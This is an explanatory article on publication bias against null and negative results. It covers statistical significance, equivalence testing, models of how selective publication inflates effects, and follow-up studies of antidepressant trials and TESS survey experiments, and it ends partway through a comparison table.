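# Publication bias against null and negative results

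## What publication bias is and where results go missing

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's result to determine whether people outside the research team see it. Researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to publish, studies that find an effect, so the published record on a question can differ considerably from the full set of studies carried out. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and the social sciences. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) call the problem deep-seated in *Ending publication bias*, a consensus statement that grew out of a workshop of researchers, funders and publishers. They add that its severity varies between disciplines and that some critics think the problem has been overstated.

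*Kay Dickersin* (2026), the Catalogue of Bias's obituary of the epidemiologist who did much to document publication bias, gives a simple example. Ten trials test a treatment. Five give encouraging results and five find little or no benefit, but only the encouraging five are published. A doctor who reads all five published papers will reasonably conclude that the treatment works. A careful systematic review can go wrong in the same way, because those papers don't mention the unpublished trials.

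Dickersin (1990), in *The Existence of Publication Bias and Risk Factors for Its Occurrence*, defined publication bias as the tendency of investigators, reviewers and editors to submit or accept manuscripts according to the direction or strength of the findings. This definition excludes selection on quality. If journals rejected only badly run studies, the published literature would be a selected sample, but a better one. The definition also excludes studies that go unpublished for reasons unrelated to their findings. The "file drawer" includes all finished but unreported studies, whatever the reason, so a large number of them does not prove bias. Dickersin describes a follow-up by Chalmers and colleagues of perinatal trials that had appeared as summary reports. About 37% were later published in full, and full publication was unrelated to the results in the summaries. Dickersin was wary of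 taking much reassurance from this because the follow-up gave no information about what happened between the data analysis and the decision to publish.

### One small trial

Suppose researchers hope that a drug shortens a chest infection. They randomly assign 50 patients to the drug and 50 to a placebo, and the patients on the drug recover 1.2 days sooner on average. That difference is the effect size. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If recovery times have a standard deviation of 4 days, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations.

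Two groups of 50 would differ a little even if the drug did nothing, because some people recover faster than others. The typical size of such chance differences, the standard error, is 0.8 days here. In a hypothesis test, the researchers assume that the drug has no effect (the null hypothesis) and work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as theirs. That frequency, the p-value, is about 0.14 in this trial. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not.

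A 95% confidence interval gives more information. Here it runs from −0.4 to 2.8 days, and the procedure used to calculate it would capture the true effect in 95% of many repeated trials. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. It also includes a benefit of two and a half days, which most patients would be glad to have.

The trial was also too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study produces a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. If the drug saves one day, a trial with 50 patients per group has slightly less than a one in four chance of detecting the effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would require about 250 patients per group.

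### Null, negative and inconclusive results

If doctors and patients agree that one day is the smallest benefit worth having, the small trial looks very different from two others that might also go unpublished.

| Trial | Days saved (95% interval) | Significant? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drug, 1,000 patients per group | 0.1 (−0.25 to 0.45) | No | Null, and precise enough to rule out a one-day benefit |
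| Same drug, 50 patients per group | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) | No | Null, but inconclusive |
| Another drug, 50 patients per group | −2.0 (−3.6 to −0.4) | Yes | Negative: patients on the drug recovered later |

A null result is a failure to detect an effect. If a small trial and a large trial of one drug both fail to detect an effect, both results are null, but only the large trial's result is also negative, because only that trial counts against the drug. A trial that finds a second drug harmful has a negative result that isn't null, since it did detect an effect. A journal that selected only for statistical significance would publish the finding of harm and reject the other two results, while a company that released only good news would withhold all three.

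Published papers often fail to distinguish null results from inconclusive ones. The Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026) uses a trial of the drug simvastatin, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as a teaching example. The planned sample of 524 patients was meant to give 80% power to detect a gain of 2.6 ventilator-free days. The paper concluded that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes", but the confidence interval ran from −0.6 to 2.8 days, which includes the gain the trial was designed to detect.

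Psychology articles often treat a non-significant finding as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that they had missed a real effect. Their coding was strict and counted soft phrases, such as a statement that two groups were similar. When an article contained several statements, the coders chose the most revealing one, which was very often the mistaken one. Counting only articles that denied the effect in the population at large still gave 54% to 62%.

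### Showing that an effect is negligible

An ordinary test cannot establish that an effect is absent, because it starts by assuming that there is no effect. Treating a null result as proof of absence would also favour weak studies, since a trial with fewer patients is more likely to come out null even when the drug works. In equivalence testing, researchers first choose a range of effects too small to matter, in this case anything from one day sooner to one day later. They then make the opposite assumption, that the true effect lies outside this range, and run two one-sided tests, one against each end. If both tests are statistically significant, they may conclude that the effect is negligible.

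A shortcut is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the range, because at the 5% level both tests succeed exactly when it does. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The large trial passes, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 days, but the small trial of the same drug fails, with an interval of roughly −0.1 to 2.5 days. The small trial has now failed both the ordinary test and the equivalence test, which is a fairly exact definition of "inconclusive". Medicine has used the method for years, but Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) still saw a need to explain it to other scientists in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* and to build a free calculator for it.

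The result of an equivalence test can depend on the range of effects counted as negligible. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) gives the example of an estimate of 0.02 with a 90% interval from −0.146 to 0.186. The estimate passes if the range extends 0.2 either side of zero but fails if it extends only 0.15. Researchers who set the range themselves can therefore pick one that gives the result they want. Preregistration (a public record of the plan before the results are known) does not prevent this, because they can register a very wide range. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or other interested parties to set it.

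Fitzgerald then applied the test to economics. He collected claims that a relationship was absent or negligible from the abstracts of articles published in five top journals between 2020 and 2023, and reran the analyses where public data allowed. This left 135 claims in 81 articles, based on 876 estimates. He used two standard benchmarks for a small effect as the ranges, 0.2 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.1. For the average claim, about 38% of the estimates could not rule out an effect as large as the first benchmark, and more than 60% could not rule out one as large as the second. The failure rates ran from 37% to 63% across different ways of averaging, which Fitzgerald revised to 36% to 63% later that year.

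A failed equivalence test means only that the data could not rule out an effect larger than the benchmark, and Fitzgerald grants that no single benchmark suits every research question. These benchmarks were generous, though, since a correlation of 0.1 exceeds over a quarter of published estimates in economics. Fitzgerald also asked 62 researchers what failure rate they would accept and what rate they expected. The median acceptable rate was 11% to 13% and the median expected rate was 35% to 38%, so these researchers already distrusted null claims, with some reason. An editor who hesitates over a null result may dislike the finding or may suspect that the study was too weak to settle the question.

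### Where a result can drop out

Results can go missing before anyone writes a paper. Suppose the team behind the small trial recorded fever, cough, sleep and days off work as well as recovery time. If the drug does nothing and the five measures are independent of each other, there is still a 23% chance that at least one reaches significance. A paper that reports only that measure leaves out the other four outcomes. The team could also drop the oldest patients, or adjust for smoking, until the effect on recovery time becomes significant, which is called p-hacking. Uri Simonsohn, on the blog Data Colada, explains that the file drawer hides whole studies, while p-hacking hides analyses within a study.

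The three faults do different damage and need different checks. A missing study hides a whole trial, while a missing outcome hides part of a trial that readers can otherwise see. P-hacking leaves no visible gap, but it makes the reported result look better than it should. A public register of trials can expose a missing study. Finding a missing outcome requires comparing the paper with the original plan, and the same comparison catches p-hacking only if the plan spelled out the analysis.

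Results can also go missing at the write-up stage. *Dealing with biased reporting of the available evidence*, from the James Lind Library, describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, in people having heart attacks. Nine of the 49 patients on the drug died, compared with one in a placebo group of similar size. The researchers put the deaths down to chance. Development of the drug then stopped for commercial reasons, and they did not publish until 1993, when they wrote that the trial might have given early warning of the danger of such drugs. According to the Library, full reporting of the studies of these drugs could have prevented tens of thousands of deaths. The researchers called their trial an example of publication bias, although the reason they gave for not publishing was commercial, and motives in real cases are often mixed in this way.

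Some reasons for not writing up results are respectable. As Curry and colleagues point out, an experiment can fail in many ways, and researchers who lose faith in an idea may stop before they have run the controls that would make the failure informative. Finishing the experiments would take time away from work that looks more promising.

Researchers who write up a null result must then find a journal that will consider it. Curry and colleagues cite an analysis by a US research institute in which 180 of 215 neuroscience journals did not explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 appeared to accept them without extra conditions. Authors deciding whether to submit may well mistake silence in a journal's guidelines for a refusal. Referees and editors can also reject a paper for its result during review. Some editors once stated their preferences openly; Dickersin quotes a remark from a 1983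 piece in the *British Medical Journal* that "negative results have never made riveting reading". However, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran a section called "Negative Results" about once a month from 1962 to 1968.

Even a published result can be hard to find, because authors may report a null finding only in a table and build the abstract around something else. The Catalogue of Bias also lists slower publication of unfavourable findings and selective citation as related distortions, so a result may not appear for some years, or may be in a paper that hardly anyone cites.

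### How the idea developed

Robert Boyle complained in 1661 that good experiments went unreported because people felt obliged to publish whole systems or nothing. An early measurement came in 1959, when the statistician Theodore Sterling went through a year of four psychology journals and found that 97% of the articles that used significance tests had rejected the null hypothesis. Sterling warned that if null results stay hidden, other teams will unknowingly repeat the same test until one gets a significant result by luck and publishes it.

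In *Consequences of Prejudice Against the Null Hypothesis* (1975), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald surveyed authors and reviewers and used their answers to model how research moves from question to publication. Greenwald also advised researchers to test a range around zero instead of exactly zero, an idea close to the one behind equivalence testing.

The name "file drawer problem" comes from *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979). In the worst case Rosenthal described, no effect exists in any study, journals publish the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, and the other 95% stay unpublished in file drawers. Rosenthal's main contribution was a way to estimate the limits of the damage by calculating how many hidden null studies it would take to overturn a published finding.

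Dickersin brought the question to medicine and, in a 1990 paper, gathered the direct evidence then available. The paper traces the term "publication bias" to a 1980 article by Smith and reports a survey that Dickersin and colleagues had sent to 318 researchers who had published trials. Of the completed trials that respondents had left unpublished, 14% favoured the new treatment, compared with 55% of their published ones. Most of the unpublished trials had never been submitted to a journal. Only 156 researchers replied, and they were reporting on their own past work. Dickersin called for researchers to register trials, and by then had already begun a study at Johns Hopkins University. It took its list of projects from ethics-board approvals made in 1980, so it did not depend on researchers to recall their unpublished work.

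## How selective publication distorts a body of evidence

Some simple arithmetic shows when Sterling's warning about repeated tests matters. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each test has 80% power, and a test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of coming out significant anyway, which is a false positive. If each hypothesis gets one test, the expected results are:

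| | Significant | Null | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False hypotheses | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 positive results, 45 (36%) are false. If journals reject all 875 null results, 36% of the positive papers are still false. Hiding null results does not change the reliability of a positive paper as long as nobody tests a hypothesis twice.

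Readers also lose 855 correct reports that an idea did not work, 20 mistaken ones, and the total number of tests. A reader who knew that 125 of 1,000 tests had succeeded could use the power and the error rate to work out the share of true hypotheses, and from that the 36% of positive papers that are false. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the field would produce 425 positive papers, and only 25 of them, about 6%, would be false. Without the null results, readers in both fields would see only successes.

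### When several teams test the same idea

Suppose five teams test each hypothesis, unaware of one another, and journals publish only the positive results. A true hypothesis fails all five tests with probability 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000, so practically all 100 true hypotheses get at least one supporting paper. A false hypothesis fails all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so about 204 of the 900 false hypotheses also get at least one. About two thirds of the 304 hypotheses with published support are therefore false.

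The five teams produce 400 true positives and 225 false ones, so the share of false papers is still 36%. But the true positives cover only 100 hypotheses, about four papers each, while the false ones are spread over 204. Someone who believes any hypothesis with at least one positive paper will therefore be wrong about two-thirds of the time, compared with 36% for someone who believes a random positive paper.

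Full publication would largely solve this. If all five results were published, a reader could accept only the hypotheses that passed at least three tests, which would include 94 true ones and one false one. Counting positive papers is a partial substitute, but it works only if few teams have tested each hypothesis. With five teams, a reader who waited for a second positive paper would accept 99 true hypotheses and about 20 false ones. With twenty teams, about 238 false hypotheses would have two or more positive papers, and 70% of the hypotheses that passed would be false. Without the null results, readers can't tell how many teams tested a hypothesis, so they don't know whether two positive papers are enough.

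*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported associations between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 that researchers had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently. Unreported null results are one possible reason among several, since low statistical power alone makes replication erratic.

### How far selection inflates an effect

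Selective publication also distorts the apparent size of an effect, even when researchers test each question only once. In the small drug trial described earlier, the standard error was 0.8 days, or 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose the drug's true benefit is the same size. Over many repetitions of the trial, the estimates would form a normal curve centred on 0.2 standard deviations, with a spread of 0.2. A positive estimate is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.392 standard deviations. If only significant results are published, every published positive estimate will therefore be at least 1.96 times the true effect.

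Statisticians call the remaining piece of the curve a truncated normal distribution, and there is a standard formula for its average. Write θ for the true effect, s for the standard error, and a for the distance from the true effect up to the cutoff, measured in standard errors. Then:

average significant estimate = θ + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of a. In the drug trial, a is (0.392 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 0.96, the height is 0.252 and the area is 0.169. The average is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.252 / 0.169, or about 0.5. The drug saves 0.8 days, but the average estimate from the significant positive trials is about two days.

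The area of 0.169 is also the trial's power, its chance of a significant positive result. With about eight times as many patients, power would be 80% and the significant estimates would average 0.225, only an eighth too high. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, and that it falls as power rises. They also proved that when power is below about 50%, the confidence intervals around significant results miss the true effect too often. In the drug example, the 95% interval from a significant positive trial would contain the true effect only about 85% of the time.

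Their remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on how large effects in the field tend to be. If true effects in the field vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, a statistician would halve the drug estimate, from 0.5 to 0.25. The correction will be too large or too small if that assumption about the field is wrong.

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with very low power (6%), in which significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7 times on average and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction. The guide also describes how an inflated estimate can make the next trial too small. An early study finds a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that the treatment cuts the rate of deaths (or whatever event the trial counts) by 35%, so researchers decide that 500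 patients will be enough. But the true hazard ratio is 0.92, and by the usual formula for such trials, they would need roughly 27 times as many events as they planned for. The second trial finds no effect, and the drug is blamed instead of the inflated first estimate.

P-hacking can either increase or reduce the inflation that selective publication causes in published averages. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish a fast kind, in which researchers rerun a whole study and leave the failures unpublished, from a slow kind, in which they shift a result through small choices such as which outliers to drop. In their model, the fast kind always increases the inflation, while the slow kind increases it when journals select weakly and reduces it when they select strongly.

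The drug example shows how p-hacking can reduce the bias. The cutoff for significance is just under 1.6 days and the published average is 2. A team that finds 1.4 days and p-hacks it to 1.6 gets published, which lowers the average. If journals had been willing to publish 1.4 days, the p-hacking would only have increased the bias. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset up to 54% of the bias in research on behavioural nudges, and added 27% to the bias in research on development aid and growth. They call this evidence suggestive, and they don't defend p-hacking, which has other harms such as extra false positives.

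### Are most published findings false?

The 1,000-hypothesis table is a simple case of the model in Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). In that model, R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. With power 1 − β and error rate α, the share of significant findings that are true is (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α). In the example, R is 1/9, so 64% of significant findings are true and 36% are false. Ioannidis also gave a version for several independent teams, which yields the two-thirds figure.

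On this formula alone, the claim in Ioannidis's title holds only if few of the tested hypotheses are true. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) calculates that at 80% power, false positives outnumber true ones only if fewer than about 5.9% of the tested hypotheses are true. At 35% power the figure is 12.5%. Ioannidis got more pessimistic results by adding a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise null analyses that researchers report as findings, for instance through p-hacking or selective reporting. If u is 10% in the 1,000-hypothesis example, 2 more true hypotheses and about 85 more false ones yield findings, and the share of findings that are false rises from 36% to 61%. Merely leaving null results in the file drawer has no such effect, because it doesn't turn them into positive ones.

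He then estimated the share of findings that are true for several kinds of research. For a well-run, adequately powered trial that starts from even odds, the estimate was 85%, and for a small early-phase trial it was about one in four. For an exploratory epidemiological study with good power, in a field with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, it was 20%. That last figure assumes a bias (u) of 30%, and without any bias the formula gives 62%.

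In a critique of *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) called its proof partly circular. They agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that the model gives studies so little weight as evidence that even a meta-analysis cannot count for much. Ioannidis (2007) replied that, even without bias, the share of findings that are true is probably below half for most research that is neither randomised nor large. His formula supports this for the exploratory study if its power is only 20%, which gives a true share of 29%, but not if its power is 80%. The dispute is therefore largely about how much bias and how little power to assume, which the algebra cannot settle. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) argues that sound methods can also produce a low share of true findings when the research is exploratory,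 and recommends validation studies as the corrective.

In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) object more fundamentally to sorting effects into true and null at all. They argue that real effects are rarely exactly zero, and that no finite amount of data could tell a zero effect from a tiny one. The table also assumes that every study has either a 5% chance of reaching significance or some much higher chance, such as 80%. Researchers could arrange that only if they already knew the effect size. In practice, power varies continuously from study to study.

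Some researchers propose asking whether a study got the direction of an effect right. They analyzed 16 collections of results, about 180,000 studies in all, from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields, and corrected statistically for selective publication. For a result that only just reached significance, they estimated a 30% to 44% chance that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction, and an 85% to 97% chance that the original had the right sign. On these figures, a failed replication is weak evidence that the first result was a fluke.

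That is reassuring about the direction of effects but not their size. In the drug example, about 99% of the significant estimates have the right sign, but the positive ones are two and a half times too large on average. Van Zwet and colleagues also limit their optimism to research that readers have no particular reason to distrust.

Dropping the assumption of exactly zero effects does not overturn Ioannidis's conclusion either. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) reran his scenarios with effects that vary continuously, and counted a hypothesis as true if its effect was larger than 0.5 standard deviations. Most scenarios still produced a majority of false findings. Under one distribution, the share of true findings from the well-run trial fell from 85% to 76%, because many effects lay just below the cutoff. A real effect of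 0.4 standard deviations counts as a false finding here, whereas van Zwet and colleagues would count it as a success if the study got the sign right, so both results can be correct. A doctor choosing a treatment usually needs to know that the benefit is large enough to matter, which the right sign alone does not show.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Scientists seldom accept a claim based on one paper. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens as papers on a claim accumulate, up to the point where textbooks state it as fact and nobody tests it again.

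In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. They publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones, where "negative" means any result that doesn't support the claim. After each publication, readers update their belief in the claim using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They assume they are seeing all the results. The process ends when belief rises above an upper threshold and scientists accept the claim as fact, or falls below a lower one and they discard it.

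Suppose tests of a claim have 60% power and a 5% false positive rate, and readers start at even odds that the claim is true. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60% against 5%), so each published positive result multiplies the odds by 12. A negative result is about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is false (95% against 40%), so each published negative result divides the odds by about 2.4. Readers who require 99.9% certainty would need three positive papers in a row to accept the claim, but eight negative papers in a row to reject it.

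Now suppose the claim is false. Out of 100 tests, about 5 will come out positive and 95 negative. If all of them are published, the evidence weighs heavily against the claim. If all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives are published, readers see 5 positives and 9 or 10 negatives. The positives multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 250,000, and the negatives divide them by only about 3,700. On average, more research then makes readers more confident in the false claim. The two effects cancel when about 15% of the negatives are published.

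Luck still decides many cases near that point, so a safe level is somewhat higher. With these error rates and the 99.9% standard, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim would probably be accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. With 80% power, many false claims were accepted when this relative rate fell below about 20% under the strict standard, or below about 30% when readers required only 90% certainty. Real rates can be lower. The paper cites a set of antidepressant trials in which negative results were published as negative at barely more than a tenth of the rate for positive ones.

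Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim as fact does not necessarily keep out false claims. A stricter standard makes the outcome depend less on chance results in the first few papers and more on the average direction of the published evidence, which favors false claims when too few negative results are published. With a false positive rate of 25%, stricter standards led to more false claims being accepted whenever fewer than about 30% of negative results were published. P-hacking raises the required share. If readers believe the false positive rate is 5% when it is really 25%, and power is 80%, about 59% of negative results would have to be published for the evidence on a false claim to favor neither side on average.

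True claims rarely failed in the model, because publication bias favours them. False claims failed more often when negative results became easier to publish as belief in a claim grew. There is some evidence that publication does shift in this way. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on bodily symmetry and mating success all reported strong links between the two, and papers finding no link became more common later.

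The thresholds depend on strong assumptions. Readers in the model never suspect that results are missing, and researchers never lose interest before the question is settled. Positive results can also point in only one direction. If journals welcomed effects in either direction, chance findings about a non-existent effect would point both ways, and a meta-analysis would expose them. Nissen and colleagues say the model concerns modest facts resting on one or two dozen studies, and does not apply to something like the link between smoking and cancer.

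### The case for leaving results out

In that model, publishing more negative results always reduced the number of false facts. A few years earlier, de Winter and Happee (2013) had argued in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* that leaving some results unpublished can be useful. In their simulation, the first paper must report an effect significantly different from zero. After that, a study is published only if its result differs significantly, in either direction, from the average of everything published so far. They compare this to turning a shower tap further when the water is further from the right temperature.

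In one simulation of selective publication, the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, each study had 50 participants, and publication stopped after 40 papers. The first papers overestimated the effect, the next ones corrected them, and the running average soon settled near the true value. After 40 papers, that average varied less between runs than the average of 40 unselected studies. A journal that published everything needed 68 papers to get an average that varied as little.

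van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*. They pointed out that it took 704 studies on average to fill those 40 places, so the selective system used 17.6 times as much research. They also argued that readers would not know how good the average was. Selection leaves a set of papers that contradict each other, and a standard meta-analysis treats the contradictions as real differences between studies and reports a larger standard error. Finally, they tried a true effect of zero, and let research stop once the published papers ruled out an effect of 0.2 or more.

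| | Publish everything | Publish only departures from the average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the average after 40 papers | 0.022 | 0.017 | de Winter and Happee |
| Studies run to fill 40 papers | 40 | 704 | de Winter and Happee |
| Standard error a reader would calculate | 0.023 | 0.051 | van Assen and colleagues |
| Studies run to rule out an effect of 0.2 when the truth is zero | 4 | 114 | van Assen and colleagues |

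The two sides largely agree about the simulation. De Winter and Happee reported that publishing all 704 studies would reduce the spread to 0.005. But they judge efficiency by the number of papers published, because reviewers and readers have limited time, while van Assen and colleagues judge it by the number of studies run, because running a study can take far more resources than writing it up. Once the studies are done, leaving 664 of them unpublished is hard to justify unless reading them would take a great deal of time. The objection about the standard error is weaker, because although readers would underrate the precision of the average, the average was still closer to the truth for a given number of papers.

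The publication rule is the assumption that matters most. When de Winter and Happee simulated journals that tested every result against zero, the average settled about 0.1 too high, as the truncated normal formula predicts. Van Assen and colleagues argue that selection works this way in many fields. De Winter and Happee concede that self-correction is probably an unrealistic assumption in many fields, and say they do not encourage selective publication.

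McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, offer a narrower defence. In their model, researchers choose between testing new hypotheses and testing ones already in print. Hiding negative results about new hypotheses often helps, but hiding failed replications does harm. Readers in the model judge a hypothesis by its tally, which is the number of positive papers minus the number of negative ones. Nissen and colleagues object that the tally discards information. One negative paper gives a tally of −1, and so do three positives with four negatives. With the 60% power and 5% error rate used above, the single negative paper is evidence of about 2.4 to 1 against the claim, while the seven papers together are evidence of 54 to 1 in its favour. Hiding some results may therefore help readers who see only the tally, but it isn't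 needed for readers who can count positive and negative papers separately.

Attention is still scarce, and in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) asked what a journal should publish if each paper takes up some of it. In their model, a paper is valuable if it improves a decision, so the best rule favours results that change beliefs a lot. The cutoff is set by weighing this benefit against the attention a paper takes up, and is unrelated to the 5% convention. Precise null results can also be worth publishing, because they keep people from overreacting to a noisy later study. However, Frankel and Kasy prove that under any publication rule that depends on the estimate, the usual estimates and confidence intervals are no longer valid for the published studies.

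Researchers also respond to a journal's publication rule. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to researchers who can manipulate their results. A sharp cutoff gives them a reason to manipulate results that would otherwise miss it. The best rule in that case sets a higher cutoff but also accepts some results below it at random, so that some unsurprising findings get published.

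*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished made sense while looking one up took more effort than repeating it, and that large language models have reversed this by searching and summarising failures at scale. If that is right, it removes much of the reason for counting papers instead of studies. It does less to reduce the time researchers spend writing up failures, and each field would still have to decide what a useful report of a failure should contain.

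## Studies followed from start to publication

The harm from selective publication depends on how much less often null results are published than positive ones. Researchers can't measure that difference from published papers alone. They can search dissertations and conference programmes for unpublished work, but they find only studies that left a trace, some of which went unpublished because they were poor. A more direct method is to start with a list of studies compiled before the results were known and find out what happened to each one.

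A list of all the studies that were started lets researchers compare the publication rates of null and positive results instead of guessing how many studies went unpublished. It also helps them tell whether an unpublished study was written up and rejected or never written up at all. Dickersin's study used ethics-board approvals. Researchers have since used a drug regulator's files, a funding programme's archive and a public register of trials, and their findings differ considerably.

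### Antidepressant trials in a regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants and searched the journals for matching papers. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

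The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published in a journal, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later review of the evidence. *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*, a news article from the day the study came out, reports that 33 of the other 36 either went unpublished or were published in a form that made them look positive. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts the number of unpublished trials at 23. One of those was positive, so 22 of the 36 went unpublished and another 11 were made to look positive. Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

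In the adjustment paper, replacing the published data with the FDA's also lowered the estimated benefit of every drug, by between 10% (fluoxetine) and 41% (nefazodone). A 41% fall means that the published effect was about 70% too large. Missing trials do not explain all of the inflation. Every fluoxetine trial had been published, so the inflation in that drug's estimate must have come from the way the papers reported their results.

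Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. They counted a trial as transparently reported if it was published with a conclusion that agreed with the FDA's. All 15 positive trials met this standard, as did 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For negative trials of the older drugs, they give a rate of 11%, slightly above the 3 in 36 (8%) in the original counts. The newer drugs' average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the published papers and 0.24 in the FDA's data. The inflation was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

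The improvement varied by drug. Of the eight negative trials that went unpublished or were published with conclusions that didn't match the FDA's, five were trials of vilazodone. The FDA had seven vilazodone trials on file, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. The other three were trials of desvenlafaxine. One went unpublished, and the other two were published in a single article that reported significant results where the FDA had found none. By contrast, all five negative trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's.

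The rules changed between the two groups of drugs, with trial registration required from 2005 and a 2007 US law making companies report results. The newer trials fit the idea that registration helps. Of the 30 trials, all 22 with a registry number were published, and the six unpublished trials were among the eight without one. However, those eight trials tested only two drugs, so the habits of two companies could explain the pattern equally well. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients instead of 148. Selecting results for significance exaggerates effects less in larger trials, so part of the fall in inflation may be due to trial size rather than more honest reporting.

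This is strong evidence about the trials it covers, because FDA reviewers judged each result independently of the authors. But the files include only drugs that won approval, and the comparison leaves out side effects. Unlike most academics, companies also have a commercial reason to withhold the results of a failed trial.

### Survey experiments from one funding programme

Academics also leave null results unpublished. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for researchers. An applicant might propose to word a question differently for two random groups of respondents. Reviewers choose the best proposals, and a survey firm runs them on a representative sample of Americans. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed the 249 experiments that TESS ran between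 2002 and 2012. For 221 of them, they found out both what the result was and whether it was published.

Every experiment had passed the same review, and TESS required adequate statistical power, so poor quality is not a convincing explanation for why some went unpublished. Franco and colleagues sorted the results into strong (the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses), null (they supported few or none) and mixed. Researchers published 62% of the experiments with strong results and 21% of those with null results. They wrote up 96% of the experiments with strong results but only 35% of those with null results, an even wider gap.

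Among studies that were written up, the result made much less difference to publication. Journals published 10 of the 17 null results (59%) and 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%). With so few null papers, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected, so these figures don't rule out bias among editors. But even if journals had published all 17, 65% of the null results would still have been missing because researchers never wrote them up.

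Twenty-six authors explained by email why they had abandoned a null result. Most expected rejection or had moved on to other work. After their TESS experiments did not support their hypotheses, two of them published papers that supported those hypotheses using smaller, less representative samples.

Franco and colleagues relied on researchers' own reports of how strong their results were, because the original proposals were not public and the intended analysis was often hard to reconstruct. A null result that had been p-hacked into significance would therefore count as strong. The gap measures what happens to results as researchers see them, which is appropriate for studying the decision to write a paper, but it cannot show how many published successes began as null results. Franco and colleagues report that the pattern holds even at unrealistically high rates of misclassification.

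The 28 excluded experiments are a smaller concern. Seven had appeared as book chapters, and the other 21 had an unknown result, an unknown publication status or both. The publication gap would still be about 20 percentage points under the least favourable assumption, which is that the 12 experiments with both unknown were published null results and the other nine were, as far as the records allow, unpublished strong results.

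### The same programme in later years

For the working paper *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed researchers who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. They received answers about 544 of 794 proposals, 107 of which TESS had funded. The table compares those 107 with the earlier experiments, excluding the mixed results.

| | Franco and colleagues: null | Franco and colleagues: strong | Moniz and colleagues: not significant | Moniz and colleagues: significant |
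|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 48 | 91 | 46 | 61 |
| Never written up | 65% | 4% | 28% | 8% |
| Published | 21% | 62% | 46% | 75% |
| Published, of those written up | 59% | 64% | 64% | 82% |

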